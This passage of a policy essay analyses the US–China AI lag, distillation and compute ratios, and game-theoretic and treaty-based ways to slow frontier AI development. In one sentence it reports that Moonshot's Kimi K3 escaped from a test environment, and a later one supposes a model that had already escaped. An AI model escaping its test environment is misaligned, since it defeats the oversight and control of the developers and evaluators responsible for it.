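The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compared the release dates of Chinese and American models with similar abilities and found an average lag of about seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that the real lag is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Adding those two months, which the headline figures leave out, would make the gap about nine months, or 15 to 16 months if Chinese laboratories had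 no American work to follow.

The second figure is based on compute. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. From how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead.

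IFP then estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Without it, the observed lag of seven months would be 13 or 14. ChinaTalk considers this estimate a little low because followers have other advantages. For example, they can buy last year's training environments cheaply and copy methods that someone else has already paid to test. ChinaTalk calls all of these advantages "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

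Both methods arrive at 13 months, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on thin evidence. IFP had to calibrate the effect of distillation partly on one company's experiments with its R1 model. The compute ratio is also uncertain. If smuggled chips or hidden rentals meant the true ratio was eight, the expected lead would fall to less than ten months. If the November rule on renting chips cut off enough foreign compute to raise the ratio to 32, the lead would grow to about 16 months.

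The size of the gap also depends on the ability. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little help, and this is the skill most relevant to both hacking and automated AI research. Chinese companies also seem to have copied this skill more than any other. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to copy their abilities in software engineering and long tasks.

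American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these defences hold, the Chinese lag should lengthen towards 13 months even without an agreement. ChinaTalk doubts they will hold completely. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and customers can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden.

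Other estimates of the current gap are similar. AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Trump claims a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he has not explained how he measures it.

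### Slowing down without China

By ChinaTalk's figures, a moderate American rule would barely reduce the US lead over China. If safety work took up 2% of the companies' compute, the lead would shrink by about three days. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the same conclusion. The calculation would be weaker if Chinese developers used compute more efficiently than American ones, but the article finds no strong evidence that they do.

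A limit designed to slow development would reduce the American lead more. Halving the compute that American companies use to improve their models would remove one of the four doublings in that lead, or about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

That is less certain for the strictest options. AI Futures Project's rule would leave as little as 5% of a company's compute for capability work. If American companies now use half their compute for this work and Chinese companies carry on as before, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold, which is worth only about two months. The loss would take time to appear because the Americans would start ahead, but a rule kept in place for years would probably let China catch up.

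The deadline is clearest if American developers halt completely. If they stopped today, Chinese developers would be about seven months behind. Catching up could take as little as seven months if the Chinese developers had already collected all the American material they needed, or 13 or 14 months if they had to rely on their own work. AI Futures Project estimates about a year.

Washington could therefore slow its developers for perhaps a year without Beijing's consent, and for longer if the limit was mild. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, but far short of the lasting halt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. The estimate also assumes that the quality of the best model matters most. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best at putting AI to use in factories and infrastructure, and an American slowdown in training would not hold that back.

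### What might bring Beijing to sign

China has little reason to accept a deal that locks in its current position behind the United States in AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to be permanently second. It recommends that Washington be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that restrains both countries.

Chips are the most direct thing to restrict, but the United States already withholds its best ones. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, so threatening to withhold those would put little pressure on China. An offer may work better. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, and he could make this conditional on a limit that inspectors could check. But the chips would help China catch up if it later broke the agreement.

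Pressure through ordinary trade would do more damage, but to both countries. China controls the supply of many critical minerals and has threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks new Chinese controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce. That truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Trump used tariffs to demand limits on AI, he would risk the agreement he has worked on all year.

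Xi might also be easier to persuade if the agreement set a ceiling on capabilities instead of freezing development. Chinese developers could then continue until they reached the American level, so Beijing would not have to accept second place, and both countries would avoid the risks above the ceiling. But the terms that suit Xi best are the hardest to sell in Washington, because Trump would have to give up a lead that he has promised to keep.

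Many people think, with good reason, that the two governments distrust each other too much to make a binding agreement. Each spies on the other's companies, an AI project is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a country that cheated successfully might gain a lead that the other could never close. War on the Rocks adds that great powers now have little interest in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

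Distrust makes inspection necessary, but it hasn't always prevented agreement. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, and each country let the other's inspectors watch the work and keep watch outside a missile factory. The two countries needed little trust because each could see the other's missiles being cut up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

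A treaty on AI would have to resemble the first of these much more than the second. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden project early enough for the other country to respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead, but they would not need to catch every hidden chip. That looks achievable for large training runs, which take months and a great deal of electricity. It may not be achievable if better methods let a developer do the same work on a few hundred chips.

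## Why so few actors can bind development

A treaty between the United States and China is the only option that could cover all twelve frontier developers with decisions by just two governments, but it would have to overcome a great deal of distrust. The table compares it with the seven other options as they stood in early December 2026.

| Candidate | Power over training | Reach | Enforcement | Durability | Incentive to slow training |
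|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive | Doubtful at home; clear over exports and federal contracts | Five American developers | Strong: Anthropic complied the same evening | June's restrictions lasted 18 days | Weak |
| A single company | Complete | One developer | None from outside | Weeks; its leaders can reverse it | Strong after an accident, weaker as costs grow |
| Companies together | Pledges only; antitrust law may forbid a joint pause | Five developers signed the accord | Audits without penalties | Until one defects | Mixed |
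| US legislatures | Congress could limit training; state laws require plans and reports | Mainly the American developers | Small fines under state law | Good once a law passes | Growing, but with many veto holders |
| EU and other governments | Indirect, through access to their markets | Developers that sell there | Fines and withdrawal from sale | Good, but exposed to trade pressure | Moderate for safety, weak for a slowdown |
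| Chip suppliers | Can stop new chips; cloud companies can cut off tenants | Most developers, at different speeds | Strong | Until Washington retaliates | Almost none |
| Chinese government | Can halt any Chinese laboratory | Seven Chinese developers | Strong for a full halt, weak for a partial one | As long as Xi Jinping wants | Weak |
| Washington and Beijing | Could cap training, if Congress agreed | All twelve | Needs inspections that do not exist yet | Either can withdraw | Weak |

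Most of the candidates lack the reach or the incentive to bind frontier development. Any chief executive in the second row could immediately stop a training run at their own company, but eleven other developers would carry on. Xi could probably stop seven developers, but he has shown no wish to.

### How many decisions each route needs

The US president alone could issue an order that would bind five developers, though he would also need Congress if the courts found that he lacked the authority. A voluntary pause by every company would need all twelve to agree, and any of them could later withdraw.

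Restricting the supply of advanced chips would take up to five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan's government could cut off most of the supply by itself, if Washington allowed it. An agreement between the United States and China would need only those two governments and would cover all frontier developers.

Suppose each party to a deal has an 80% chance of agreeing and decides independently. Two parties would both agree 64% of the time, five would all agree 33% of the time, and twelve only 7% of the time. Real governments and companies watch each other, so one party's decision to sign or refuse can lead others to do the same. The 80% figure is also optimistic for Trump and Xi. But the arithmetic explains why people who want a limit keep returning to the routes that need the fewest signatures.

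### Why the list is short

Frontier training is extremely expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued until 2030, developers could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than now. One projection cited earlier puts the cost of a leading training run in 2028 at $6.6 billion. If a run cost $5 million, hundreds of universities could pay for one, and two governments could hardly monitor them all.

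The hardware is also in few hands, from the factories to the data centres, so a government can find most of it.

The twelve developers are in only two countries, so one decision by the US government can bind five of them, and one by the Chinese government can bind the other seven. If each developer were in a different country, a binding agreement would need twelve governments, even if the costs and chips were the same. This concentration is partly luck, and it would change if a group of middle powers built a frontier model of their own.

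### Authority without incentive

The same concentration leaves very few people with the authority to act, and most of them don't want to. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (Leicht and Singer, September 2026), describes what pacing would take. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a paced rate of research and how to check it. The government would then have to remove legal barriers and write the companies' consensus into law so that none of them could defect. Leicht thought Trump was uninterested and Congress unlikely to act in time.

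Trump has not become more interested since. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch it and be careful, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Beijing also rejected the calls for a slowdown, but Singer thinks this probably reflects the current rivalry and may not be permanent. He expects China's position could change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already escaped from a test environment, but no slowdown followed, so one minor incident is evidently not enough to cause one.

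Many people have an incentive to bind frontier AI development but lack the authority. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed the letter on pacing by mid-September, and none of them can bind a competitor. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous capability but can't stop a developer from building on it. Amodei wants a limit on all frontier companies and has authority over only one, so he has asked governments to impose it.

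Part of the mismatch comes from what officials lose by acting. A president who halted training would take the blame for the fall in share prices and for any gain by China. Everyone in the world would benefit from the lower chance of disaster, but if the policy worked, nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. The small-town mayor considering whether to cut off a data centre had the same problem.

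### Why small numbers help

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain, because each person benefits whether or not he contributes. In a dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) wrote that a group may overcome this problem if it is small or if its members face "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether they have done their share.

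Suppose there are twelve developers, and any that restrains itself loses 5 units of value from lost sales and delayed research. Its restraint also makes the world safer, which is worth 2 units to every developer, including itself. If only one developer slows down, it loses 5 and gains 2, so it ends up 3 worse off. The other eleven each gain 2 without slowing down.

If three developers slow down together, each gets 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. An outsider gets the same 6 and gives up nothing.

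| Developers showing restraint | Gain for each of them | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 19 | none left |

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used *k* for the size of the smallest group that can gain by restraint. The group's members may resent the free riders, but they are still better off than if nobody had acted. Here *k* is three, so only three of the twelve developers need to trust each other.

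But each of the three would do still better by leaving. A developer that quit would get 4 from the two that remained, instead of 1, and those two would then each have a net loss of 1 and would quit as well. However many developers take part, each can save 5 and lose only 2 by dropping its restraint. Even with all twelve taking part, a defector would get 22 instead of 19.

An enforceable order removes the temptation to hold out. Suppose the government fines any developer 4 for refusing to slow down. If three developers already comply, a fourth that refuses gets 6 and pays the fine, which leaves 2. If it complies, it gets 8 and gives up 5 by slowing down, which leaves 3. Every developer therefore does better by complying, and once all of them do, each has 19 and none pays a fine. Only a fine above 3 makes complying the better choice. The New York and Illinois laws don't limit training, and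 even if they did, their $3 million penalties would be far below the real equivalent of 3.

The chief executives who endorsed pacing in September and kept training are in much the same position as the ice hockey players who gave Schelling his title. After Teddy Green suffered a serious head injury, another player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. He said that if the league required helmets, they would all wear them and nobody would mind. One of Green's teammates declared that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston's televised games showed him still playing without one. Some of the chief executives have likewise asked for a rule that would apply to all of them.

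#### Governments as ready-made groups

Schelling pointed out that groups are especially important if they already have members, a way of making decisions and a way of enforcing them. A national government is such a group. If the US government orders its five developers to slow down, each of them gains 5 in the example, or 25 in total, whatever China does. The Chinese government would gain even more by restraining its seven. On these numbers, both governments should act at once, without a treaty.

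They don't, because the example omits the value of being ahead. Suppose the American government would lose 30 if it slowed down while China raced, and would gain 30 if it raced while China slowed down. Slowing down alone would leave it 5 worse off, because 25 minus 30 is −5. If China did slow down, the American government would get 95 by slowing down too and 100 by racing. Racing would be better in both cases, so it would need an agreement that China could enforce. If the lead were worth only 20, the American government would do better to slow down whatever China did.

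*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar two-state model to calculate how bad each outcome must be for pausing to serve a state's own interest. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), too, a country that restrains itself alone is exposed, but both countries benefit if both restrain themselves. In all these models, a government can move from racing to restraint without becoming less selfish if it comes to fear AI more or care less about its lead.

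Olson's distinction between "inclusive" and "exclusive" goods helps explain why the lead matters so much. Safety is inclusive, because one developer's safety takes nothing away from another's. Groups that want an inclusive good welcome new members and can tolerate a few who don't contribute. Market share is exclusive, because whatever one firm wins, another loses. Firms trying to hold down output together usually need every firm in the market to take part, since a single holdout can expand and take all the benefit. That firm can also demand most of the gain in return for joining.

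An AI pause would make everyone safer, but a developer that refused to join could take the others' customers. If Musk were the last holdout among the American companies, he could set his own terms for joining. A government order would remove this bargaining power because it wouldn't require his agreement.

#### A model of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up frontier AI development. Gan models three laboratories progressing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but the first to reach the final stage is likely to get a larger share of the commercial prize.

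In the model, the three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint gain, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. The risk falls only because the rule removes the incentives to hurry, since the laboratories are no more altruistic under it.

At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Ordinary impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the danger it causes the others would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075 to save a month, so competition for the prize must account for the remaining nine-tenths. The model also implies that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, and that if one slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

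The precise figures deserve little weight because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's illustration, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the assumed speed. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the contest matters less but still explains a large part of the extra danger. The more robust result is that, under rules like those in the White House Accord, audits can make research safer without reducing what each laboratory in the model gains from speeding up.

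The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, disputes that small groups do better, because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. This is a good point about projects that need money or volunteers, such as paying for inspectors or pooling markets to put pressure on developers. It applies less to a limit on training, where ten developers that comply can't make up for an eleventh that builds the dangerous model. As Leicht put it in September, if even one major developer defects, the world still faces almost as much risk.

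### The test ban of 1963

At least once, a very small group of states has restrained a dangerous technology while others stayed out. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in under two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty that September by 80 votes to 19, and more than 100 countries eventually joined.

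France and China refused to join the treaty. China denounced it as an attempt by the nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly, and Chinese newspapers described Amodei's proposal in much the same way in 2026. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty was still worthwhile for the three states that negotiated it, which made three enough in Schelling's terms. Those states had carried out nearly all the atmospheric tests up to then, so most of the radioactive fallout stopped even though France and China kept testing. Waiting for France and China to join would have taken years and given each of them a veto.

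The three states had an easier task than governments trying to limit AI would have. France and China could not have overtaken the superpowers by testing a few bombs a year, while an AI developer seven months behind could take the lead during a pause. Each side could also detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

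The 1963 test ban treaty also required little of its signatories. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out roughly twice as many after 1963 as before. The closest AI equivalent might be an agreement not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, which would prevent some harm while development continued. The test ban is good evidence that three governments can reach an agreement quickly without everyone else, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to stop developing a technology.

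### The people who can undo a decision

A list of one or two deciders may be too short, because judges, legislators, investors and voters can undo a limit that a leader announces. Four directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but his employees and Microsoft forced them to take him back within five days. The Pentagon's label on Anthropic survived in the appeals court by a single vote. The same is true of treaties in Putnam's account of negotiation as a two-level game, since each leader also needs approval at home. On this view, the consent of hundreds of people matters even for an agreement between two countries.

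This objection holds for long restraints but is much weaker for short ones. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, and Commerce lifted it before any court ruled on it. An order that Trump signed in January 2027 could run for two years before his successor took office. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to overrule him, so judges and Trump himself could end the order soonest. A ten-year halt would have to survive at least two presidential elections and would need far more support.

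Starting a limit on development also takes fewer people than keeping it in place. A law is harder to cancel than a president's order, so those who want a lasting limit have reason to seek a law, even though more people must agree to it.

#### The danger of having so few

People who fear concentrated power might not want so few actors to be able to bind development. An official who can stop every developer can also stop all but one, the kind of favouritism critics of the June letter feared. He could then take over the remaining company's models for his own purposes. Two governments that together controlled all frontier development might also use it to dominate everyone else.

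Schelling warned in a footnote that a group's success in disciplining its members may be bad for everybody outside it. His examples included racketeers enforcing a code of silence and conspirators organising a monopoly. A joint pause by AI companies is suspect under antitrust law for the same reason.

If one person decides alone, he may also misjudge the danger in good faith, and nobody else can correct him. A president could make this mistake by overestimating the danger as well as by missing it.

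The usual remedies are a rule that treats every company alike, a statute that sets out when officials may act, and quick review by a court. These help, but each gives someone new a chance to delay or block a limit. A government with several months to decide has time for these safeguards, but it might not have that long if a model had already escaped.

### How the list could grow

Few actors could bind development because frontier training is expensive and easy to find. Barnett describes how training could become cheaper or harder to find, and rates how hard each change would be to reverse. Four of these changes would multiply the number of people who would have to cooperate for a limit to work.

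#### The spread of chips

If chips spread to many small owners, inspectors may not be able to find them all. By the count given earlier, about 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China. The 18% in other countries would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice what OpenAI was using. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the shares stay the same, those countries will have more than 22 million by the end of 2027, which is more than the whole world had two years earlier.

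Most of these chips are in large data centres that a cooperative government could inspect. Smuggled chips are the worse problem because they leave few records. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing power instead.

#### Algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast better training methods erode a compute threshold range even more widely than Barnett's 3- to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar ability and found reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there are few suitable models to compare.

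The table shows the effect of these rates on a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The draft treaty from Barnett's institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until the model takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
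|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

These times are probably too short for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could explain most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as compute increases. Someone with 16 chips would therefore gain much less from past progress than the averages suggest, though the finding partly relies on extrapolation.

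Algorithmic progress doesn't bring a small developer to the frontier, because the leaders use the same methods with five times more compute each year. The number of projects at the frontier could stay small or fall while the number able to reproduce today's models rises quickly. That rise matters if today's models, or next year's, are dangerous enough to need a limit. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

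#### Distributed training

A developer might also train one model across many small clusters in different places. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws. The project showed that the method worked, but at a scale far below the frontier.

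Barnett gives no rate of improvement, but notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on more efficient methods. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a careful developer might disguise it. Lowering the size limit for clusters would be more reliable, but would bring many more owners under inspection.

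#### Released models and the open-weight lag

Once someone publishes a dangerous model, a limit on training comes too late for that model. So the open-weight lag, the time between the best closed models and open ones of similar ability, is a rough measure of how long governments have to act. The strongest open models are Chinese, so this lag is probably close to China's, which ChinaTalk estimates at about nine months.

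Governments would have that long to act after an American company finished a dangerous model, before anyone could download a similar one. The lag could grow if American companies prevented copying or if Beijing enforced its proposed export rules, but it would end as soon as any one developer published a similar model.

Gan argues for openness. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. In Gan's model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work secret. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, and it would not contain a model that was already dangerous.

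#### More countries, less time

Politics could also lengthen the list of actors able to bind development. Barnett warns that a deal between the two leading countries would be harder to extend to the rest of the world if fewer governments took sides. The United States and China are both trying to organise supporters. By November, 26 countries had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, and 37 had joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. But neither country can promise that its partners will follow its lead, because Pax Silica isn't binding, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore wants to work with both American and Chinese systems.

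An agreement could also become harder to maintain even if everyone obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing during a pause, so the later a secret project starts, the sooner it can reach the level where development stopped. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months at the start of a pause, and the number of chips it can use grows 2.5-fold a year. A project started two years later would have about six times as many chips and might need only two months. Inspectors would have to find it much faster, and the burden of such close monitoring could eventually outweigh what either country gained from the agreement.

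Barnett rates most of the technical changes as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but gives several political obstacles, including companies' lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspectors, the mildest rating, "reversible". A government that doesn't want to act now could therefore change its mind later and find that it can no longer act. It may get no warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's capabilities until it is trained.
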